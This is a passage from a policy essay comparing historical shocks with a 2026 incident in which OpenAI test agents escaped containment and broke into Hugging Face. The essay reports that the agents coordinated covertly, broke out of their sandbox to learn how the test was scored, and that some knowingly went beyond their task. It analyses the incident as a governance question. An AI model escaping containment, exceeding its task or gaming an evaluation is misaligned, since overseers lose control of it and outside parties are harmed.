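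A president could add AGI to the mission's goals by signing another order, and the laboratories could start work with the people and machines they had. A much larger program would need money from Congress, since the order depends on available appropriations, and help from the companies, which have the strongest models. An expanded Genesis Mission is therefore a more likely quick response to an accident than the program the Commission described. Officials could still call it a Manhattan Project, because the order already makes that comparison.

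### What was ready for caution

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the main American AI safety law in force. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans, protects employees who report dangers, and gives companies 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state can fine companies that break these rules, but the law does not let it order a company to shut down a model.

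The runaway agent might not count as an incident under SB 53. A loss of control qualifies if it causes death or injury, and the two-day outage hurt nobody. The company would still have to report it if the agent had deceived its developers to get around their controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue past the 15-day reporting deadline about whether that had happened.

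New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it does not take effect until January 2027. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required outside audits and the ability to shut down a model completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026, but the first audits are not due until 2028.

Stronger schemes existed as drafts. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have worked much like a licensing system. Developers would have had to submit advanced AI to an Energy Department testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those who released it without complying. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement that would limit the computing power used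 to train AI. Its rules are detailed, but it would need the support of both the United States and China.

The table compares what each plan offered at the time of the July 2026 break-in.

| Plan | What could happen within days | What had to wait | Who would be in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DX rating for AI | Suppliers fill the project's orders first | Money for the orders | Secretary of defense |
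| Contracts with AI companies | More work within existing budgets | Large multiyear contracts, which need Congress | Pentagon |
| Forcing a company to cooperate | A threat, or an order the company could challenge in court | Clear authority from Congress to demand new products | President |
| Genesis Mission | A new order adding AGI to its goals | Money from Congress for a larger program | Energy secretary |
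| SB 53 | Some incident reports | A new law to let the state stop a model | California's emergency office and attorney general |
| RAISE Act | Nothing | Reports from January 2027 | New York State |
| Outside audits | Voluntary audits | Compulsory audits in Illinois from 2028 | The companies, until the state requirement starts |
| Federal testing bill | Nothing | Passage by Congress | Energy Department |
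| Draft international agreement | Nothing | Agreement with China and approval in Washington | Nobody yet |

Federal officials could start on all four plans for going faster without a new law, which gave those plans a clear advantage in speed. States ran the safety laws, which mostly produced information. But the fast start would not last long without money. The president could use ratings and a new order to show action by Friday, but a program on the scale of the original Manhattan Project would still depend on Congress months later.

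The table also makes caution look weaker than it was. Stopping a model requires legal authority and an official willing to use it, but no electrical transformers and hardly any money. The Commerce Department showed this when it suspended Fable 5. The Defense Production Act can also be used for caution. President Biden used its information-gathering powers to make companies report on their training runs and safety tests, as Rozenshtein recounts. Trump rescinded Biden's order, but the text still exists, and a president could sign a new version almost immediately. A president's preferences would therefore matter more than the list of plans suggests.

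### Preparing for the next incident

Some safety advocates want more plans for caution written before the next accident, because an accident could make compulsory oversight or a pause politically possible for the first time. Kingdon's theory supports this advice, since the window for action may close before anyone can draft a law. Judging by the Genesis order, such a plan should name an official in charge, cite an existing legal power and list tasks with dates. Most proposals for a pause lack at least the official and the legal power.

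Preparation also has dangers. People who have spent years on a plan will be tempted to see every incident as the one they were waiting for, and may exaggerate it. They could then have less credibility when a more serious accident happens. People with a plan for a crash program face the same temptation.

A plan written for one kind of event may not fit the next. In July 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board, and many officials suspected a bomb. President Clinton appointed a commission on aviation safety and security, and by October Congress had passed a law with new measures against bombs. Experts had discussed some of these ideas since a bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. The measures may have been worthwhile, but they would not have prevented the explosion, because investigators later concluded that vapor in a fuel tank had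 ignited, probably after an electrical fault.

An AI accident could produce the same mismatch, whether the plan is to speed up AI development or to restrict it. If an owner lost control of a running agent, neither a DX rating nor a limit on training new models would help stop it. The objection is strongest against plans that commit the government to one remedy, and weaker against arrangements that would be useful in almost any incident, such as deciding in advance who can order a model offline and who gets the company's logs on the first day.

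## What happened in earlier shocks, from Sputnik to DeepSeek

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957, and within weeks some Americans were calling for a Manhattan Project for missiles. President Eisenhower refused, although almost everyone in Washington already regarded the Soviet Union as a mortal enemy. Evidently, a frightening event doesn't always produce a crash program, even when people already have a strong frame for interpreting it. Four questions help compare Sputnik with other shocks: what frame people already had, what the event showed, which interpretation of it prevailed, and what the government did that it probably wouldn't have done otherwise.

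### Sputnik and the project Eisenhower refused

Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Many Americans concluded that they were losing, although the launch did not prove that the Soviet Union had many such rockets or was ahead in nuclear weapons.

When Sputnik launched, an alarming report on nuclear war was almost ready. The National Security Council had ordered several studies of fallout shelters and civil defense in April 1957, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. One group, the Security Resources Panel, widened its study to ask whether the country could survive a nuclear war. Its members told Eisenhower on November 4 that a Soviet attack could destroy America's bombers on the ground, and that a war could kill or injure half the population. Their final report, *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear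 Age* (1957), is usually called the Gaither report, after the panel's first chairman. It called for about $44 billion in extra spending over five years, more than half of it on shelters, when the annual defense budget was about $38 billion.

Eisenhower brought up the idea of a Manhattan Project for missiles at the November 4 briefing, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957). He had considered it about five years earlier, and his advisers had told him, then and again that fall, that it could slow the work down by uprooting the missile programs the armed services were already running. The objection also applies to AGI, since a government that took over the companies' research might lose months to the reorganization.

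Eisenhower also disliked "government by crisis." He thought Americans would carry a heavy load for a couple of years but not indefinitely, and he expected the contest to last until the Soviet Union changed from within. When someone advised him to call for a short burst of effort instead of talking about a forty-year problem, he thought that would give people the wrong idea. American spy planes had also been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found no large missile force, which gave him another reason for calm that he couldn't share with the public.

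The full council heard the report three days later. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles objected that it covered only the military side of the struggle, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). Dulles pointed out that the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when the United States was stronger than it had ever been in peacetime. The council sent the report to the departments for comment, and in January it asked for more reports. (Eisenhower had wondered aloud how long the meeting's contents would stay secret. The Washington Post published the panel's main conclusions before Christmas.)

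Sputnik still changed a good deal. Eisenhower asked Congress for more than $1 billion in extra defense money. In 1958 the government created ARPA, a Pentagon agency for advanced research, and NASA, the civilian space agency. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Supporters of federal aid to education had been trying to pass a similar law for years, and a Senate aide suggested putting "defense" in the title. This fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows, in which advocates use events like Sputnik to push proposals they already have.

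John F. Kennedy continued the criticism of Eisenhower in the 1960 election campaign, warning of a "missile gap." Intelligence analysts had thought the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles within a few years, but by September 1961 they had used satellite photographs to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, much as the Manhattan Project had continued after the German threat had gone.

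The crash program came after a second shock. In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and six weeks later Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the moon. The Apollo program cost about $25 billion and was run by NASA, which had been created in response to Sputnik. Eisenhower's refusal shows that a president can resist a crash program, but even a moderate response can create the agency that later runs one. The Genesis Mission could similarly end up running a crash program for AGI.

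### September 11 and Iraq

Sputnik was a Soviet achievement, so people needed little framing to see it as a reason to compete with the Soviet Union. September 11 is a better test of whether existing ideas shape the response to a crisis, because the evidence pointed to Afghanistan, while the United States already had a policy of supporting regime change in Iraq.

In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to support the removal of Saddam Hussein. The act allowed up to $97 million in military aid to Iraqi opposition groups but did not authorize the use of American troops. For three years the policy achieved little. Then 19 members of al-Qaeda, a terrorist group based in Afghanistan, carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001, though none of the attackers was Iraqi.

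Iraq entered the discussion within hours. An aide's notes from that afternoon show Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asking whether the intelligence was good enough to hit Saddam Hussein at the same time as Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. Four days later, at Camp David, Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, urged President Bush to go to war against Iraq, according to Time magazine. *Development of UK strategy and options, 9/11 to early January 2002*, part of Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war, recounts that a Pentagon paper for the meeting named three priority targets: al-Qaeda, the Taliban government of Afghanistan and Iraq.

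Bush chose Afghanistan first. *Afghanistan Was First Priority After 9/11, Rice Says* (Gilmore, 2004) reports that Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, later stressed this to the commission that investigated the attacks. The first response therefore fit the evidence, and supporters of the older policy lost the first argument, but they didn't have to win immediately. In January 2002 Bush named Iraq as part of an "Axis of Evil," and three days later General Tommy Franks briefed Rumsfeld on the latest version of an invasion plan, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. American troops invaded Iraq in March 2003.

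Officials gave another explanation, that after September 11 they could no longer accept the risk of Saddam Hussein giving terrorists chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Many probably believed this, although Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles. But North Korea was closer to having a nuclear bomb, and Bush did not invade it. The invasion probably required both fear of another attack, which can explain why the government accepted more drastic measures, and the earlier focus on Saddam Hussein, which helps explain why it used them on Iraq.

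### Atomic control in 1946

The shock of Hiroshima in August 1945 did not make Americans feel behind, because the United States had built the atomic bomb. It also led people to take warnings of a danger to all humanity unusually seriously. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, attribute this partly to the recent war, which had made radical ideas more acceptable, and partly to the prestige of the scientists who supported those ideas.

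In March 1946 a State Department committee proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. The United States would hand over its own bombs and factories in stages. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed. In January, General Groves had given Congress the opposing view, arguing that "we must have the best, the biggest and the most" unless an enforceable agreement outlawed atomic weapons.

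News about the Soviet Union, rather than the bomb, changed the mood. In February 1946 the public learned of Soviet atomic spies, and the diplomat George Kennan sent a telegram from Moscow arguing against cooperation. Support for international control fell. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan at the United Nations in June, had made it much tougher. It threatened violators with swift punishment, removed the Soviet veto in atomic matters and required a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up much. The Soviet Union instead proposed destroying all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. In December a UN commission passed Baruch's plan ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946). The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security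 Council, and it went no further.

Sears saw the episode as a contest that the defenders of the nation won against the defenders of humanity. His case study begins in 1942, according to *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, so it includes the years when the bomb was a secret wartime project. The history fits his theory, but it is weaker evidence that the talk in Washington decided the outcome, because a more generous American offer would probably have failed too. Stalin had launched a crash program in August 1945, and forty years later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarizes a 2026 journal article building on Sears's work, concludes that Truman was only half persuaded of international control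 and that Stalin seems never to have considered it.

After Hiroshima showed how dangerous the bomb was, the Soviet Union sped up its own bomb project and Britain restarted one. People worry that a frightening AI accident could likewise push countries to speed up AI development. The bomb's danger really was proof of power, though, because its owner could decide where to drop it.

The United States also didn't slow down when it had a comfortable lead. Groves usually estimated that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away, partly because of a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and he persuaded Truman that the monopoly would last. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By then the American arsenal had grown from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100. This is another discouraging precedent for the plan to build a lead in AI and use it to work on safety.

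### The Cuban missile crisis

The same two governments came much closer to disaster in October 1962, after American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. By then both had organized their budgets, armies and alliances around the rivalry, so it was about as securitized as an issue can be. Kennedy's military chiefs urged air strikes and an invasion. He ordered a naval blockade instead, and after 13 days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

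In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly moved nuclear missiles to Cuba, within about a hundred miles of Florida. This seemed to give the United States a reason to compete harder, but the crisis also showed Kennedy and Khrushchev how little they controlled. On October 27, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. One of Khrushchev's letters took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded.

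In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Advocates of caution had plans ready this time. Diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and people had suggested a hotline before the crisis.

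The crisis was not the only cause of the treaty. Parents were worried about radioactive fallout in milk, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him a reason to improve relations with the United States. The treaty allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after signing it than before. After the crisis, a Soviet diplomat warned John McCloy, who had earlier advised the Gaither panel, that the Americans would never be able to make the Soviet Union back down like this again. By the end of the decade, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles.

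So the crisis produced some restraint without ending the race. The agreements were fairly easy to accept because neither side had to give up any weapons, and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. Both also had enough bombs to make a nuclear war unwinnable. If officials believed the first country to reach AGI could dominate the world, they would have much more to lose by holding back.

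### DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment"

Of the five shocks, only DeepSeek was about AI. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company released R1, a model that anyone could download and that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. A week later, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment." Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he added that cheaper AI could be a good thing.

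R1 showed that a Chinese company with fewer advanced chips could stay within months of the American leaders. It didn't show that China had overtaken them or that the Chinese government had a crash program, since DeepSeek belonged to a hedge fund. Many people misunderstood the widely quoted training cost of under $6 million, which covered only the final training run of the earlier model R1 was based on. It left out research, failed experiments and the price of the chips.

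The interpretation of DeepSeek as part of a race prevailed almost immediately, but people who shared it disagreed about what to do. Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek made export controls on chips more important. Others thought it showed that the controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. Even Schriver, a commissioner who supported the Manhattan Project proposal, connected the shock to a different policy that was already under discussion. In the interview where Kuiken defended the proposal, Schriver told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" as the administration considered tighter export controls.

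The government briefly tightened its chip export controls. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier rules. In July it reversed course, and in December Trump agreed to let China buy the more powerful H200. The administration's AI Action Plan, released that July, relied mostly on private companies. It promised faster permits for data centers and fewer regulations, and did not propose a government program to build AGI.

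Much of this was under way before the market panic. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centers, on January 21. Two days later Trump ordered officials to write the action plan and remove rules that held back AI. DeepSeek may have made these policies easier to defend, and it probably contributed to the April controls, but it is hard to name a major program that would not exist without it. The Genesis Mission came ten months later and had a different purpose. The United States created no agency in response to DeepSeek comparable to ARPA or NASA, which it founded after Sputnik.

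### What survives the choice of cases

The table sets the five cases side by side. "Shared danger" means a danger that threatens both rivals.

| Shock | Frame already in place | What the event showed | Reading that won | What probably would not have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima and atomic control, 1945-46 | Wartime secrecy and growing distrust of the Soviet Union | One bomb could destroy a city | Shared danger at first, then rivalry | A faster Soviet program; a serious but failed plan for international control |
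| Sputnik, 1957 | Rivalry with the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union had a powerful rocket | Rivalry, but Eisenhower refused a crash program | ARPA, NASA and the education act, at least in 1958 |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Rivalry with the Soviet Union | A rival's boldness and both leaders' lack of control | Both | The hotline; probably an earlier test ban |
| September 11, 2001 | Support for regime change in Iraq | Al-Qaeda could kill thousands of Americans | Al-Qaeda first, Iraq later | The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq |
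| DeepSeek, 2025 | Technology race with China | China was close behind | Race | Perhaps the brief controls on the H20 |

Five famous, hand-picked cases can't show how often frames decide the response to a shock. The outcomes are also hard to judge. Belfield's *Nathan Sears* (2023), a tribute by a fellow researcher, questions whether Sears should have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, given that the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons program ever. It also suggests limits on missile defenses as a good example of cooperation between great powers. Dropping the convention from the successes would make the record of cooperation look worse, and adding the missile defense limits would make it look better.

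The source of the shock matters too, and none of the five shocks was an accident caused by AI. Sputnik and DeepSeek were achievements by a rival, so even someone with no earlier opinion would naturally have seen them as part of a race. They are weak evidence of how officials would treat an AI's escape from an American laboratory. The atomic bomb and the Cuban crisis involved a shared danger, but that danger was easy to understand. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the accident risks of AI are subtler and depend more on theory, and that governments may have to decide before anyone has seen a vivid example.

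When there is only one historical case, Zaidi and Dafoe recommend paying more attention to how people made decisions than to the final outcome. Judging by how they made decisions, officials reached for policies they already knew, whether regime change, federal aid to education or a test ban. The existing frame had much less influence on how far they went than on which policies they chose. Eisenhower and Kennedy both held back despite strong advice to go further, in a rivalry with the Soviet Union at least as intense as the current one with China.

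The largest responses also tended to come late. The moon program followed Sputnik by more than three years, and the invasion of Iraq followed September 11 by 18 months. In both cases the first response was more moderate or fit the evidence better. So a government that reacted calmly to the runaway agent's two-day outage might still start a crash program a year or two later, especially after a second shock.

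## How the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in was interpreted

Unlike the earlier shocks, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an accident caused by AI. It was hard to interpret as part of a race with China, because the agents and the company they attacked were American and no foreign state was involved. People who wanted to make it a reason to compete with China pointed to the way Hugging Face defended itself.

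### What happened and who established it

On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and passwords. The company had stopped the intrusion and told law enforcement. It did not know whose agents they were or which AI model they used.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and a stronger, unreleased model. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. OpenAI later added that the agents had also used four accounts on other services, and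 it took the unreleased model out of use.

OpenAI then let three outside investigators spend six days at the company. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Some recognized that the attack went beyond their assigned task and joined anyway.

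The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from what they published. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. Even so, the report is better evidence of a loss of control than people usually get after an accident. It came too late to shape the first interpretations, most of which were settled by the end of July.

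### Five days without a culprit

After the attack, Hugging Face advised others to have an AI model ready to run on their own computers before they are attacked. Its staff had first asked commercial models to help analyze what the intruders had done, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the requests for containing real attack code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, on Hugging Face's own computers. Hugging Face added that its advice was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

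David Sacks, who had been the Trump administration's AI czar, used the break-in to argue for fewer restrictions on American models. He wrote on X that there was no reason to limit them on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway: "We're only making ourselves less competitive." *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported the remark on July 20, a day before OpenAI's admission. The Chinese company Moonshot had just released a strong new model, Kimi K3, and some investors and policy analysts were already complaining that too much concern about safety was holding the United States back. Sacks's proposal was close to what Senator Ted Cruz had wanted in 2025.

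Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a different lesson. He told Forlini that defenders need open models, which they can run "without asking anyone's permission." Delangue's business depends on open models, and he had already opposed restrictions on them.

Sacks commented while nobody knew whose agents had carried out the attack. Existing frames should matter most at that point, and he used one he already had. But he complained about American rules and did not suggest that China was behind the attack, though Chinese involvement would have been a much stronger reason to race.

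### An uncontrollable system or a careless company

After OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, the control reading became much more common, but its supporters disagreed about what had failed. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, blamed the technology, telling Fortune that AI models are "fundamentally unpredictable and ultimately uncontrollable" (Nusca, *OpenAI*, July 22, 2026). If he is right, a more careful company could have had the same accident.

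In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, J.B. Branch (2026) of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, blamed OpenAI because it chose to build such a capable system, chose how to test it, and chose to leave safeguards off. Describing the agents as "rogue" can hide those decisions. In *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, Hendrix (2026) reported that many observers suspected OpenAI of shifting the blame to its AI when it called the incident "unprecedented."

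METR's findings fit both accounts. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but the company had mistakenly given many of them impossible tasks, and those agents were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. The two accounts lead to different remedies. Enforceable rules could make a careless company more careful. But if nobody knows how to control the systems, rules about testing would help less, and slowing everyone down would be the stronger remedy.

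Most politicians and campaigners who spoke up in July asked for rules. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who had already called for laws to slow AI down, wanted mandatory independent testing, disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). On July 31, dozens of organizations signed Public Citizen's letter *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), which asked for a congressional investigation and legally binding safeguards. The signatories also argued that America's responsibility went beyond winning a race for technological supremacy.

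On the same day, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to request a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were worried that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company had failed to notice in time. They also raised Sacks's point that guardrails can stop defenders from using AI. An official could evidently hold both concerns at once, and a Republican could worry about control even though the party's leaders talked mostly about winning.

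Interest in the break-in was limited, however. When Altman visited Congress on July 29, a reporter asked whether Hugging Face had come up, and he answered "not really," according to thezvi's AI newsletter, *AI #179 Part 2*.

### Those who thought it didn't matter

Many people denied that the break-in was a warning. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column by a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, described three arguments from users of the social network Bluesky. Some called the attack a marketing stunt by a company that needed investors. Others said a program has no intentions of its own, so only the people who instructed it matter. A third group said the agents had merely imitated hacker stories in their training data.

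The simple form of the marketing argument is hard to believe, because OpenAI had attacked a partner and exposed itself to a police investigation. A more plausible, weaker version is that OpenAI benefited from describing a security failure as proof of how capable its models were. The company did this to a mild degree when it stressed their "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and argued that defenders needed models like these. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Hendrix that no laboratory would want such an incident. Nguyen, who spent decades in the national security establishment, recalled that many security specialists had also dismissed Anthropic's earlier warnings about its Mythos model as hype until they checked them.

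The other two arguments could both be true without making the break-in less serious. A company whose servers are under attack doesn't much care whether the attacker has intentions or where it learned its methods. But these arguments fit a view many people already had, that AI is an overpriced product that its makers exaggerate. On that view, a frightening story about AI is a reason to trust the industry less, rather than a reason to race or slow down.

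### From a petition to Amodei's essay

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement.

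Reporters connected the statement with the break-in. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote that the incident seemed to have caused alarm inside the laboratories. But the statement, reprinted in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, doesn't mention the break-in. The signers said they worried that AI would soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. Anthropic had made nearly the same argument in June, including the point that the world had no tools for pacing development. The argument was therefore older than the break-in, though the break-in probably helped it get attention and perhaps signatures. One OpenAI signer, however, cited "recent events" as a reason to spend more on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

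The statement is a version of the control reading that accounts for the race. It says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. On this view, competition is the obstacle to safety, and the remedy is an agreement that binds everyone. The signers included many of the most senior people at the AI companies, but they were a small minority of employees. One count based on LinkedIn figures put them at about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

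After METR published its findings, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last one. In a September 4 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on a common pace immediately, without waiting for the federal government.

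On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who helped train Anthropic's models, resigned with a warning that the companies were "gambling with our lives." His post on X had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares, which makes it harder to dismiss the warning as marketing. But his resignation is weak evidence about the break-in, because SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he left over the prospect of AI that improves itself, the same concern as in the July statement.

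Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face in his September 12 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier." According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the attack was one of his two reasons for deciding that AI development had to slow down. The other was the speed of recent progress, partly due to AI that helps build its successors. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better behaved might take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also disclosed that Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents.

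Amodei proposed three steps. Anthropic would give independent evaluators desks, badges and access comparable to those of its own risk teams. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, for which they would need an exemption from American antitrust law. Finally, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, possibly over a "speed limit" on self-improving AI, which Amodei compared to the treaties that limited nuclear missiles in the 1970s. *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

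Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders watch its work but doesn't slow it. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doubted that the measures matched the danger Amodei described. Sacks objected that companies frightened by their own models could slow down without anyone's permission, and suspected them of wanting rules that would protect them from newer rivals. The companies usually answer that a laboratory that stops alone only gives the lead to a less careful one. That is a fair argument against stopping completely, but it is a weaker reason to do nothing, because OpenAI paused parts of its work after the break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), and it remained one of the leaders.

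When asked on September 13 whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, President Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins." The Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) adds that he thought winning would help deal with the risks. Michael Kuiken gave Axios a similar answer about losing control of AGI. The next day Trump called the fears a "hoax," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

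Chinese state media were suspicious of the essay for the opposite reason. The Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. So in both countries, people brought up the AI race mainly in response to a proposed remedy. Trump could argue that a slowdown might cost the United States its lead without claiming that the break-in showed a Chinese threat. Seeing AI as a race can therefore shape the response to an accident without changing what people think happened.

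### What people made of the Chinese model

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is a good test of how much framing matters, because everyone agreed that it happened but drew different conclusions from it. Sacks took it as a sign of American weakness. Junade Ali, a British cybersecurity specialist, mostly argued against guardrails, which he called "overzealous", and wanted security teams to have better tools. He said little about which country was winning.

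Two later discoveries weakened Sacks's argument. The attack had come from American models running with some of their safeguards off, so it also showed what such models can do without those safeguards. And according to Platformer, the Trump administration had required the companies to restrict their models' cyber abilities before releasing them. If so, Sacks was criticizing a policy of the administration he had served. Neither point proves him wrong, since a model could be dangerous in a laboratory test and still be too restricted for customers. But he had presented the guardrails as needless, and they now looked more like a clumsy response to a real danger.

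Justin Sherman, a technology policy analyst, saw the same fact as proof that the two countries depend on each other. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argued that if Washington had already banned Chinese models as a security risk, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that refused to help. He accepted that Chinese models might contain hidden flaws and that they compete with American ones, but wanted officials to judge each use on its merits instead of by country of origin. His argument drew on an older debate about how far the United States should cut its technology ties with China.

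The example doesn't quite prove interdependence. Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run itself, and an American one would have done just as well. But no American model of that kind came close to the best models, as Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, told Hendrix. He concluded that the idea of a single AI race "falls apart" unless people say what the race is for. American companies led in raw ability, while Chinese companies led in models that a company could use without the maker's permission or knowledge.

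Delangue and his allies drew a lesson about openness, in which China hardly mattered. On July 27 the chipmaker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose more than 40 members, including Hugging Face and Microsoft, promised to share open security tools. Platformer judged it to be mostly a lobbying effort, launched while the administration was considering sanctions on Chinese models. An open letter led by Nvidia had made a similar case a few days earlier. Amodei, whose company did not sign, replied that Anthropic had never wanted to ban open models. According to Willison, he also warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than the United States. He thus talked about Chinese models in terms of a race in July, before arguing in September for slowing down.

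The case for open models has a serious weakness. Nguyen argued that criminals would make use of them faster than defenders, who have to protect many systems at once, and nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. Webster also noted that Hugging Face was lucky to have the hardware to run a full-size model. A small company might not have been able to run one.

OpenAI chose a much simpler remedy, adding Hugging Face to a program that places fewer restrictions on trusted defenders. That would fix most of what went wrong for Hugging Face's staff without a faster AI race or a general move to open models. Sacks, Sherman and Delangue all wanted larger changes, which already followed from their respective views before the attack.

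### Whether anyone called for a Manhattan Project

The table lists the main reactions in order. Some of them, such as the lab employees' statement, followed the break-in without referring to it.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Main concern | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Guardrails can lock defenders out | Keep a capable model ready on one's own computers |
| July 20 | David Sacks | America is becoming less competitive | Fewer limits on American models |
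| July 20 | Clem Delangue | Attackers ignore guardrails | Open models for every defender |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Safety must keep up with ability | Better containment and monitoring, access for trusted defenders |
| July 22 | Greg Casar | AI has almost no rules | Mandatory testing and disclosure |
| July 23 | Sherman | Simple views of the US-China race | Judge models by use, not by country |
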